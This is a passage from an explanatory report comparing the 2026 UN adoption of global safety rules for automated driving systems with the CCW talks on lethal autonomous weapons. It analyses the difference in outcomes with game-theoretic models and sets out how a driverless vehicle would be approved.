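# Zero-sum and non-zero-sum structures in the international governance of autonomous systems

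## Two negotiations in Geneva and their results in 2026

The international governance of autonomous systems means the rules that states make together for machines that act without a human operator, such as driverless cars, uncrewed ships and some weapons. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body that meets in Geneva, adopted the first global safety rules for self-driving vehicles. Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States supported them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

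Five months later, in the same city, states made much less progress on weapons. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, met for a week in November. They had to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the CCW's name for weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (quoted in Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028. States put off deciding whether it will be binding, according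 to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### What a driverless car and an autonomous weapon share

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out actions in the physical world without a human directing each one. It need not be intelligent. A piloted drone becomes an autonomous system once software, rather than the pilot, steers it and decides when to release its bombs.

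Take a delivery van with no driver and a small armed drone, both carrying the same model of camera. The work each machine does has three stages:

1. Perception. The camera turns the scene in front of it into data, perhaps with help from a sensor that measures distance.
2. Classification. A neural network, a program that engineers have trained on labelled images, marks one patch of the picture as a person and another as a truck, and attaches a probability to each label.
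3. Action. Control software chooses a response and sends commands to the motors.

If the network reports a person twenty metres ahead, the van brakes. The drone could fly at the person and explode. The camera, the processor and a good part of the network might be identical in the two machines. What differs is the rule that links the label to the response, and the explosive. (The overlap has limits. Soldiers hide from drones and try to fool them, which pedestrians rarely do to vans, so the drone's builders would need other training data.)

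Neither forum could therefore regulate only the shared parts without also covering the other's machines, so each regulates a function. For WP.29 it is the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task (steering, accelerating, slowing down and signalling) while it is active. For weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention".

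The CCW's wording is longer and less settled. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed LAWS since 2017, agreed in September 2026 to describe such a weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, and without intervention by a human operating the system. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The international lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), argues that the change matters, although the group's chair said that it did not. For example, a military weather station may feed data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The station was not part of the weapon under the old wording, but its status is less clear under the new one.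 In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the parts that make up "the weapon" may also change from one attack to the next.

This is less of a problem with cars, because a regulator approves a type of vehicle, including whatever the manufacturer has installed in it, and can say in advance what the rule covers.

### Standards, regulations, protocols and declarations

Governments and companies have several ways of writing down what a machine must do, and they differ in whom they bind.

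A technical standard is a document that specifies how to build, measure or test something, so that products from different makers fit together or reach the same level of safety. Following it is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. The International Organization for Standardization publishes many standards, including one on the safety of electronics in road vehicles.

A regulation has legal force, so a manufacturer cannot lawfully sell a non-compliant product where the regulation applies. WP.29 has no power over carmakers itself, so its regulations take effect through two treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries that apply a UN regulation recognise one another's approvals, and a manufacturer need not repeat the whole approval in every market. The 1998 Agreement provides for global technical regulations, which each state adopts through its own procedure, without mutual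 recognition. States can add to the text when they adopt it. One delegate described a national rule based on the draft global regulation for ADS "with additional and more detailed provisions", according to session reports reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these documents.

A protocol is a treaty attached to another treaty, and it binds only the states that consent to it. A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols and may decline the rest, so even a successful negotiation on LAWS would not have bound a government that did not consent to the resulting protocol.

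A non-binding declaration records what governments intend or consider right. Breaking it may embarrass a government but is not a breach of law. The GGE's September report, which contains a "set of elements" for a possible instrument, is non-binding. States adopted it by consensus, but it creates no legal obligations between them. In March, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, pointed to the difficulty of reaching consensus on "even non-binding elements", ThePrint reported.

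A voluntary standard that every large buyer requires can change more machines than a legally binding protocol that the main producers refuse to join.

The November decision is a real but small step. The experts had been working under a mandate from 2023 to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, records in the report of a CCW meeting. An "instrument" is any text that states might agree on, binding or not. The new mandate moves the experts from the elements to the instrument itself and sets a date.

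States also disagreed over the verb. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and that states had settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, names Russia as the country that refused. The noun probably matters more than the verb. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. The word "convention" had fixed the form of that agreement from the start, while the form of an agreement on LAWS is still undecided.

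### The two forums

WP.29, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), writes common rules for the construction and approval of vehicles. Countries from well beyond Europe take part. Government representatives draft the rules and vote on them. Industry representatives also attend, and the session reports record that OICA, the international association of carmakers, praised the speed of the work on ADS.

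The forum's output is varied and mostly routine. According to a Council of the EU paper preparing the Union's position for the session of 23 to 26 June, WP.29 can adopt new UN regulations, global technical regulations and resolutions, and can amend existing ones. The session's agenda included a proposed regulation on liquid hydrogen, and WP.29 amended roughly 90 existing regulations so that they would still make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. The driving rules came to a vote on Wednesday 24 June (The Star, *UN adopts new driverless rules*, 2026).

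The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) makes clear that there are two texts, though news reports tend to speak of one set of rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) covers the UN regulation for approving vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), and its *ADS* (2026) summarises the global technical regulation. Both texts are based on the idea that the manufacturer must prove the system safe and keep monitoring it on the road. A working party sent both drafts forward in January. In March they still contained passages in square brackets, which usually mark wording that delegates have not settled, and these had to be resolved by June. The FIA welcomed the result but called it the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

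The CCW has a different purpose. As its full title states, it is meant to ban or restrict the use of conventional weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. States adopted it in 1980 as a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general terms and leaves the specific rules to protocols. It now has five protocols, each on one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference every few years. They can adopt a new protocol, give a group of experts a mandate, or issue a report. All of this takes consensus, which in the CCW means that one objection can stop a decision.

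The states parties take part in the CCW talks, and some other governments attend as observers. The attendance list for the 2025 meeting (UNODA, 2025) also includes the European Union, the Red Cross, UN bodies concerned with disarmament and mine clearance, two universities or academic institutes, and campaign groups such as Stop Killer Robots. It names no arms manufacturer. Carmakers speak openly at WP.29 about rules they will have to follow, whereas weapons makers exert any influence they have on the CCW through their governments.

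### The question and the candidate explanations

Some states cooperated in one negotiation but not the other, though many governments wanted rules in both. Three members of the European Union, which backed the driving rules, also proposed a protocol on LAWS. These were Austria, Belgium and Ireland, which joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in the proposal. The United States is the clearest case of a government that took opposite positions, supporting common driving rules in June and resisting a treaty mandate on LAWS in November. UN News does not name Russia among the supporters of the driving rules, but its list covers only some major car markets, so the omission is not evidence that Russia objected.

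The majority for binding rules on LAWS is also a little less firm than "around 100" suggests. The figure matches a count by Stop Killer Robots, which JURIST gives as 98 states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. A government can be open to negotiating without committing to the result.

Participants in the November talks disagree about how successful they were. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement by the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, calling the mandate "a significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, praised a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half full or half empty. The chair had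 a reason to present the week as a success, while the campaigners had one to keep up the pressure. But they agree that no state took on a legal obligation or even promised to negotiate one, which is the point that matters for the comparison.

WP.29 deals with market access and road safety, while the CCW limits the means of warfare. The forums also differ in their voting rules and the interests represented, and two cases cannot show which difference explains the different results. They were also at different stages. In June, WP.29 delegates voted on finished drafts, whereas in November, CCW delegates were deciding whether to begin negotiating. A fairer counterpart to November would be WP.29's first agreement to start writing rules for ADS. The comparison does show one government, under the same administration and in the same year, treating two kinds of autonomous machine quite differently.

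Five explanations are in play, and more than one may be true:

- Payoffs: common driving rules may leave every participant better off, while limits on weapons may cost the leading military powers more than they gain.
- Relative gains: a government may turn down an agreement that would benefit it because a rival would benefit more, and it may mind this more in military matters than in trade.
- Verification, the means by which parties find out whether the others comply: a regulator can test a car before it goes on sale, while armies are unlikely to let a rival examine the software in their weapons.
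- Voting rules: the 1958 Agreement lets a large majority adopt a regulation, while any single party can block a decision in the CCW.
- Framing, meaning how governments perceive and describe what they stand to gain or lose: officials may approach driverless cars as a shared safety problem and autonomous weapons as a race, whatever the underlying interests are.

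## Zero-sum, mixed-motive and coordination problems

Explaining the two Geneva results by payoffs requires a way to describe the payoffs. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides one. A game has players, a set of options for each player, and an outcome for every combination of choices. Each outcome gives each player a payoff, a number representing how much that player values the outcome overall. A state's payoff may include money, safety, prestige and anything else its government cares about.

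### What zero-sum means

A game between X and Y is zero-sum if their payoffs add up to zero at every outcome. It is constant-sum if they add up to the same number k at every outcome:

$$u_X(s) + u_Y(s) = k \quad \text{for every outcome } s$$

Two heirs dividing a fixed sum of money, k, are playing a constant-sum game if their shares add up to k however they divide it. Subtracting k/2 from every payoff turns this into a zero-sum game without changing what either player prefers, so people usually call both kinds of game zero-sum.

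An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. In a constant-sum game, every outcome is Pareto-efficient. The payoffs of X and Y always add up to k, so if moving from one outcome to another gives X an extra amount d, Y loses exactly d, and vice versa. Drawing lots between outcomes does not change this, because the average payoffs also add up to k.

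A treaty moves its parties from one outcome to another. If a governance problem is zero-sum, any treaty that helps one side hurts the other, and the side that would lose should refuse to sign.

This holds only if the list of outcomes is complete. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which applied game theory to bargaining and nuclear deterrence, Schelling (1960) points out that bribes and threats can make room for a deal in what looked like pure conflict. Linking two disputes can do the same. Suppose states X and Y dispute a fishing ground worth 1 to X and 3 to Y, and an oil field worth 3 to X and 1 to Y. In each dispute alone, one state gets the resource and the other goes without. But if X starts with the fishing ground and Y with the oil field, swapping them raises each state's payoff from 1 to 3.

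The fishing ground also shows that adding up payoffs can mislead. The total is 1 if X holds it and 3 if Y does, yet the two states have nothing to agree on. Their payoffs have no natural common unit, and changing the units can make the totals equal. Varying totals are therefore only a quick sign that a game is not zero-sum. A safer test is to look for two outcomes that both players rank the same way. If both prefer t to s, no choice of units will make the game zero-sum.

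### Why most wars are not zero-sum

Schelling thought that almost no war is zero-sum. The interests of two enemies are completely opposed only in a war of extermination. In any other war, both sides can lose, and both can gain by limiting the damage or not fighting at all.

Suppose two evenly matched states dispute a province worth 10 to either, and a war would do each 4 worth of damage in deaths and ruined cities. Fighting gives each an even chance of winning the province, which is worth 5 on average, or 1 after subtracting the damage. Splitting the province evenly gives each 5. They may still quarrel over where to draw the line, but any split that gives each state more than 1 is better for both than war. Schelling compared this to a strike, which does not succeed by ruining the employer and may be most successful if it never takes place.

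The same situation can involve both conflict and common interest, but this is easy to miss. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalls a visit from John Strachey, an economist and former British defence minister who was writing about disarmament. Strachey had known that enemies could have interests in common, but until he read Schelling's book he had thought of conflict and common interest as separate things.

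Schelling called such a situation a mixed-motive game. To distinguish it from other kinds of game, he imagined Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty on separate trains, unable to communicate, each having to decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins by avoiding Moriarty and Moriarty wins by catching Holmes, the game is zero-sum. If both win a prize for getting off at the same station, whichever it is, the game is one of pure coordination. If both gain by meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at another, the game is mixed-motive. Later writers on international politics also count this mixed-motive version as a coordination problem, because the players most need to make matching choices.

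### Two matrices

Suppose two markets, X and Y, each choose between two safety rules for driverless cars, A and B. X's manufacturers already build to something like rule A, and Y's to something like rule B. If the rules differ, every manufacturer that sells in both markets has to design and test its cars twice. Each cell of the table lists X's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative, and for most purposes only their ranking matters.

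| Vehicle rules | Y chooses A | Y chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **X chooses A** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **X chooses B** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

X and Y might settle at a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) notes that John Nash proposed this in 1951 as a general solution for games. When both markets use rule A, switching would lower X's payoff from 4 to 1 and Y's from 3 to 1, so both using A is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, so is both using B. X prefers A and Y prefers B, but each prefers the other's rule to a mismatch.

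Regulators who can talk to each other have a large advantage here. The game has one more equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, picking its favourite rule with probability 3/5. X and Y then end up with different rules 52% of the time. Each averages 2.2, which is less than the 3 it would get by accepting the other's favourite rule.

Now let X and Y be rival military powers, each deciding whether to hold back from some new weapon or to build it.

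| Arms | Y restrains itself | Y arms |
|---|---|---|
| **X restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **X arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Y holds back, X gets 4 by arming rather than 3, and if Y arms, X gets 2 rather than 1, so X does better by arming whatever Y does. The same is true for Y. Both therefore arm and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This game is called the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its only equilibrium is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient.

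Neither game is zero-sum, because the total payoff depends on the outcome. It is 7 or 2 in the vehicle matrix and ranges from 4 to 6 in the arms matrix. The safer test gives the same answer, since X and Y both prefer either common rule to a mismatch, and both prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. A treaty could help both sides in either game. A government's refusal to negotiate over a weapon therefore doesn't prove that its interests and its rival's are wholly opposed. The two might be in a situation like the arms matrix, where a good agreement exists but each side has a reason to break it.

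### Coordination and collaboration

X and Y have a reason to agree in both games, but they need different kinds of agreement. In *Coordination and Collaboration*, the political scientist Arthur Stein (1982) used "coordination" for agreements that pick one of several equilibria, and "collaboration" for agreements that hold the parties to an outcome that is not an equilibrium.

A coordination agreement is largely self-enforcing, because any party that leaves it is immediately worse off. If X drops rule A while Y keeps it, X loses 3 points without any court or inspector stepping in. Stein gives the example of the common railway gauge in Western Europe. Another is the rule that every flight control centre must have enough English speakers on duty to direct foreign pilots who do not speak the local language. A state may still break away to push the others towards the rule it prefers. It does so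 publicly, because leaving in secret would put no pressure on them, and it accepts the loss to itself.

In collaboration problems, the main worry is secret cheating. If X and Y agree to restrain themselves, X can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by arming while Y keeps its word. The agreement must therefore define cheating, and each party needs a way to detect it quickly. Stein's examples include the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arms, and the International Coffee Agreement, whose members shared out the market and set up an elaborate system to monitor one another. Stein later had doubts about the arms example and, in *Why Nations Cooperate*, which reprints the article, challenges the standard view of arms races as Prisoner's Dilemmas because rivals may care more about their relative position.

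In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) objected that scholars were treating the Prisoner's Dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. Snidal compared it with a coordination game while varying the number of players, the number of rounds, the options available and the distribution of power. The two games lead to different conclusions about how formal institutions have to be, how stable and adaptable they are, and what role a dominant state plays in them. Snidal meant the coordination game to supplement the Prisoner's Dilemma.

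### Choosing an agreement and keeping it

A self-enforcing agreement may still be hard to reach. Both common vehicle rules are efficient, so neither side can appeal to the general good in choosing between them. Economists call the set of efficient outcomes the Pareto frontier. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that states' disputes over radio, telephone networks and satellites were about which point on the frontier to choose, not how to escape an outcome that was bad for everyone, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Who got what depended largely on relative power. In broadcasting and satellite imaging, where power was unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, they made no common rules. They did make rules for sharing the radio spectrum, which no state could settle alone, and those rules changed as power shifted.

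The vehicle matrix shows one way power might work. Suppose X is large enough to adopt rule A first and stick to it. Y then has a choice between payoffs of 3 and 1, and takes 3. Y has gained from the common rule but may well resent it.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues against classifying problems as either coordination or a Prisoner's Dilemma. Governments can almost always write a treaty in many ways, so they must first bargain over which version to adopt. They must then usually make sure that everyone keeps to it. Arms control involves bargaining over which weapons count and how many each side may have. Vehicle rules can also involve enforcement, because a regulator might approve a domestic manufacturer's driving system too leniently, and mutual recognition under the 1958 Agreement would then extend that approval to other markets.

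Fearon's model puts the two problems in sequence. Two states face two possible deals. A deal worth z to state 1 is worth 1 − z to state 2, so they rank the deals in opposite orders. State 1 gets x from the deal it likes better and y from the other. Each state holds out in the hope that the other will concede, and pays a cost, c₁ or c₂, for every unit of time without an agreement. Once one of them gives in, they carry out the deal as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each could gain in the short run by cheating. If both deals are enforceable and the states do not settle immediately, the expected wait for an agreement is

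$$T = \frac{x - y}{r\,[\,1 + c_1 + c_2 - (x - y)\,]}$$

where r is the rate at which the states discount the future. A low r means that they care a lot about later years. With x = 0.7, y = 0.3, costs of 0.2 each and a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected wait is four years. If the discount rate falls to 5%, the wait doubles to eight.

Fearon accepts that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, because states can punish cheating later. But a state that will live under a treaty for decades also has more to gain from better terms, and so more reason to hold out for them. This challenges an older argument that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time.

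The model also implies that states have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect that they could enforce neither deal. The serious negotiations that outsiders observe are therefore mostly ones in which enforcement already looked manageable. If WP.29 delegates had little trouble with cheating, that would not show that cheating is unimportant to cooperation in general. A state that declines to open talks on LAWS may dislike the goal, or it may doubt that anyone could enforce the result.

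### Payoffs, beliefs and statements

People who call a contest such as the development of military AI "zero-sum" may mean that its payoffs are zero-sum, that governments believe they are, or that governments say they are. The payoffs, which are what the parties would actually gain or lose from each outcome, are part of the problem's structure, while beliefs and statements are part of its framing. Some invented cases show that each can be zero-sum without the others.

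In a hypothetical case, two states share a river, and a gate divides the flow between them. Farmers on both sides use all the water they get, and it is worth the same to both. The two governments wrongly believe that there is a large aquifer under the border, and they announce a partnership from which everyone will gain. Every movement of the gate takes from one state what it gives to the other, though nobody thinks or says so. Real cases this purely zero-sum must be rare because, as Schelling argued, most conflicts include some outcome that both sides want to avoid.

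In the arms matrix, mutual restraint would raise both states' payoffs from 2 to 3. Suppose ministers in X are nevertheless privately convinced, without grounds, that anything Y would sign must harm X by as much as it helps Y. They stall, while their diplomats speak warmly of common interests to keep allies happy.

Y's negotiator in the vehicle talks might say, without believing it, that rule A would be a gain for X entirely at Y's expense. The negotiator knows that Y would get 3 under rule A and only 1 without an agreement, but hopes that X will accept rule B. Fearon notes that in most bargaining neither side knows the least that the other would accept, which makes such bluffs possible.

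There is some evidence that governments can misjudge payoffs. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, studied the nuclear arms race using a survey of the US Senate and of stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, along with both governments' declarations. Plous concluded that the two sides saw different payoffs and that neither view was accurate. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, calls this pattern a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side most prefers mutual reductions and most fears disarming while the other arms, but thinks the other would most like to be the only one armed. This belief can keep both sides arming when neither wants to, though it is not quite the same as believing that the contest is zero-sum.

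Plous acknowledges that the superpowers' preferences resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma for much of the Cold War. Whether a government is in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a perceptual dilemma matters because the remedies differ. He suggests that a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit could end a perceptual dilemma, presumably because the steps would correct the rival's false belief. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, the rival would welcome the same steps but keep arming.

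### What would count as evidence of payoffs

A sceptic could object that the matrices explain nothing, because the theorist has read the payoffs off the results. The theorist draws a coordination game for driving rules because states agreed on them, and a Prisoner's Dilemma for weapons because they did not. Fearon similarly complains that the whole approach gives no guidance on what states prefer, so most of the work goes into arguing about preferences. Plous's findings make the difficulty worse, since two states in a perceptual dilemma arm just as they would in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

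The objection is valid against any payoff matrix inferred from the outcome alone. Answering it requires evidence of the payoffs from another source, preferably from before the negotiation ended.

For vehicles, the evidence could be what manufacturers told their governments about the cost of building two versions of a car, or a comparison of manufacturers' existing models with each draft rule. The vehicle matrix would be wrong if the cost of mismatched rules were trivial, or if a large market did best by keeping its own rule whatever the others chose.

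For weapons, the most useful thing to know is whether a state would still want the weapon if it were certain that its rival would never have it. The arms matrix assumes that it would, because it ranks arming alone (4) above mutual restraint (3). If it would not, mutual restraint is an equilibrium too, and the states are in an assurance game. Planning documents and war games from before the talks might settle the question if people outside the government could see them. Surveys are easier to get but are weaker evidence, because a senator may give whichever answer sounds best. For the 1993 article, Plous asked members of the Australian and Israeli parliaments to estimate what US and Soviet leaders wanted, which is better evidence of how the arms race looked to others than of the leaders' own preferences. Military budgets are hard to fake, but they may not show why a state is arming, since a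 frightened state may buy the same weapons as an ambitious one.

A matrix is also somewhat more credible if it predicts facts that nobody used to construct it. On Stein's account, delegates with a coordination problem should argue openly about which rule to adopt and spend little time on how to catch cheats, while delegates with a collaboration problem should spend a good deal of time on definitions and inspection. Researchers could check these predictions against the records of both Geneva forums, whatever the final votes were.

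Even with good evidence of payoffs, a matrix would simplify the negotiation. Each matrix has two players with two options, whereas many governments take part in each forum, and ministries within one government may want different things. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) also repeats Schelling's warning that an equilibrium may have little influence on what states do if only a mathematician could find it. Regulators can see without any theory that a common vehicle rule is an obvious goal, but it is much less likely that any of them has ever chosen a rule at random with probability 3/5.

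## Common safety rules for driverless vehicles

Real driverless vehicles fit the vehicle matrix only if countries and road users, as well as manufacturers, gain from a common rule.

### Who gains from a common rule

Suppose a company builds driverless delivery vans and earns €10,000 on each one, before compliance costs. Designing and testing the van to meet a safety rule costs €30 million per rule. The company could sell 10,000 vans in country A, 6,000 in B and 2,000 in C. If each country has its own rule, the company makes a profit of €70 million in A and €30 million in B. It stays out of C, where it would earn €20 million and spend €30 million. If all three countries share a rule, the company spends the €30 million once and sells in C as well, and its total profit rises from €100 million to €150 million.

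Country C gains too, because it would otherwise have had no vans at all. Its regulator also saves the work of writing and updating a rule. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), which recommended a vote for the ADS rules, gives the example of the EU, which repealed more than 50 of its own vehicle directives and relied on UN regulations instead. Real savings would be smaller than in the van example, since engineers would still have to adapt the van to each country's road signs and traffic laws.

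Road users can gain from the evidence that a larger market produces. Fatal crashes are so rare that a test fleet reveals little about them. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million km. If the vans were exactly as dangerous, the probability of their covering n km without a fatal crash would be

$$P = e^{-n/100{,}000{,}000}$$

This falls to 5% at about 300 million km, so a clean record over a much shorter distance is weak evidence that the vans are safer than people. A hundred test vans, each driving 50,000 km a year, would take 60 years to cover 300 million km. Ten thousand vans in service across several countries would take about seven months. Regulators can pool such records only if they share them and if manufacturers everywhere count the same events, which a common rule makes possible.

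Officials have been more confident about the economic gains than their evidence supports. The Commission called the effect of the June proposals on trade and on the competitiveness of EU carmakers "very positive", but gave no figure. According to the preamble to the draft global technical regulation, quantitative data on costs are lacking. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, pointed this out in comments to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. The association argued that differing rules raise costs and delay deployment, but did not quantify either effect.

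Other accounts broadly agree. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers feared a vehicle developed for one market might be shut out of others. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, said that fragmented rules had caused developers extra work. His department submitted drafting proposals during the negotiation, so he is not a detached observer.

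In February, four months before the vote, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation filed comments that criticised the text over 22 pages but urged the United States to vote for it. Its members apparently wanted a common rule even though they disliked much of this one. Carmakers have an interest in describing foreign rules as a burden, but because the comments came before the vote, we do not have to infer their preferences from the result.

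An economist could estimate the gain from harmonisation by checking whether car trade grew faster between pairs of countries that both began to apply the same UN regulation than between other pairs. This would probably overstate the effect, because countries that expect to trade many cars have the most reason to share rules. There is no such trade record for driverless vehicles yet.

### From parking aids to driverless vans

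The work on ADS grew out of rules on steering. For years UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, let a car steer itself only at speeds up to about 10 km/h, enough for parking. In January 2026 Canada's delegate traced the new rules to talks a decade earlier on automatically commanded steering, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs. In June 2018 WP.29 gained a working party for automated and connected vehicles (GRVA), which took over this work.

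WP.29 adopted UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, in June 2020. It allowed a car to do all the driving on a motorway at up to 60 km/h (raised to 130 km/h in 2022), while the person behind the wheel stayed ready to take over. Because the task was narrow, the drafters could describe a competent human driver in numbers. When another car cuts in, the model driver in Regulation 157 takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. The system should avoid any cut-in collision that this driver would avoid.

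Nobody could write such a model for every junction, cyclist and set of roadworks that a city van might meet. The ADS drafts therefore rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on how the manufacturer manages safety, what evidence it presents and what it reports afterwards. Japan's delegate, a co-chair of the drafting group, explained this to WP.29 in March 2026, according to session reports attached to GlobalAutoRegs' record *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

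This approach developed in stages. All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* traces the draft to a 2022 framework document that set out general principles and to June 2024 guidelines on requirements and test methods. That same month, the UN told reporters that agreed rules could be ready by mid-2026, according to The Star's *UN: Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves* (2024), and the forecast proved right. Estimates of how long the work took depend on the starting point. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, gives roughly ten years for the whole process, while NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) counts five years of work on the draft regulations.

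GRVA approved both drafts in January 2026. NHTSA then asked the American public for comments, and experts met in Shanghai in February to work on open issues, including data storage and audits. In May, GRVA restored the agreed content of one working paper, which the drafting group had left out. At the same meeting, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some delegates asked whether a van would then have to respond to insects, and GRVA postponed the question until July.

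On 24 June the committees that run the two treaties adopted the texts now numbered UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports 92 accompanying amendments, which cover 88 existing regulations according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). NHTSA has been making similar amendments to American standards, some of which assume a human driver. One requires a label about tyres on the driver's side of the vehicle, which a driverless vehicle may not have. Others require windscreen wipers and defrosters so that a human driver can see out.

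Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July and gave them six months to object. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, within about a month.

### One van from design to approval

Suppose that Regulation 185 is in force and the van company applies for approval in an EU country. Its engineers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system will drive. According to Sidley, the draft global regulation requires this definition to include geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. The company chooses one city, streets with limits of up to 50 km/h, day and night, and no snow. A narrow domain means fewer situations to test, so it makes sense to start small and expand later.

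The company must also run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until long after the vans are on the road. For example, if a supplier changes the chip in a camera, someone has to decide which tests the company must repeat. Internal and external auditors periodically check that the company follows these procedures.

The van is tested in simulation, on a test track and on public roads. In simulation, engineers can make a virtual child run into the road thousands of times, at different distances and in different light. The results are unreliable if the simulated brakes are better than the real ones, so the company has to show that its simulator is credible, for instance by repeating some of the runs with a dummy on a test track. Trials on public roads then expose the van to situations that nobody thought to simulate. Under draft guidance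 discussed in April and May (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), the company would have to analyse the root cause of any crash during these trials and, if the ADS played a part, show before approval what it had done in response.

All of this goes into the safety case, which uses claims, arguments and evidence to show that the van is safe enough for its domain. One claim might be that the van responds at least as well as a careful driver when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck. The company would divide this claim into detecting the pedestrian, predicting their path and braking in time, and present evidence for each part, such as night-time camera tests for detection and track measurements for braking. The overall claim is that the system is free from unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

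The approval authority audits the safety management system, examines the simulator and reviews the safety case. It may then run its own tests, which under the draft guidance can take place within the van's domain, at its edge or outside it. For example, an official might simulate a sudden snowfall to check whether the van detects that it has left its domain and stops safely. The van must also carry a recorder for safety-related data.

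If the authority approves the van, other countries that apply Regulation 185 recognise the approval. In January, Switzerland's delegate asked whether the rules on an authority's competence would also bind authorities that only receive approvals from abroad. The British delegate answered that they would bind only the authority granting the approval. Country C therefore needs no ADS experts of its own, but it has to trust those of the country where the company applied.

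In addition to approval, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets national requirements for authorisation and operator licensing, as Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation*. The company must also keep monitoring its vans, notify authorities promptly of the most serious events and report periodically on broader trends. The carmakers' association complained that the draft's threshold for injuries, "medical attention", might cover someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that tests products, wanted manufacturers to also report the distance driven with the system on, because a count of crashes alone does not give a crash rate. For example, NHTSA's existing reporting scheme produced reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADS between June and December 2025, which could be alarming or reassuring depending on how far the vehicles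 had driven.

The rules cover vehicles with no one at the wheel, such as the van, and cars in which a person must take over when the system signals. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) too narrowly describes the framework as one for fully driverless vehicles. The draft global regulation requires some cars to check that the person who may have to take over is awake and correctly seated. The FIA warned that a car that can drive itself in a test may still confuse an ordinary owner, and said that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

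### Type approval and self-certification

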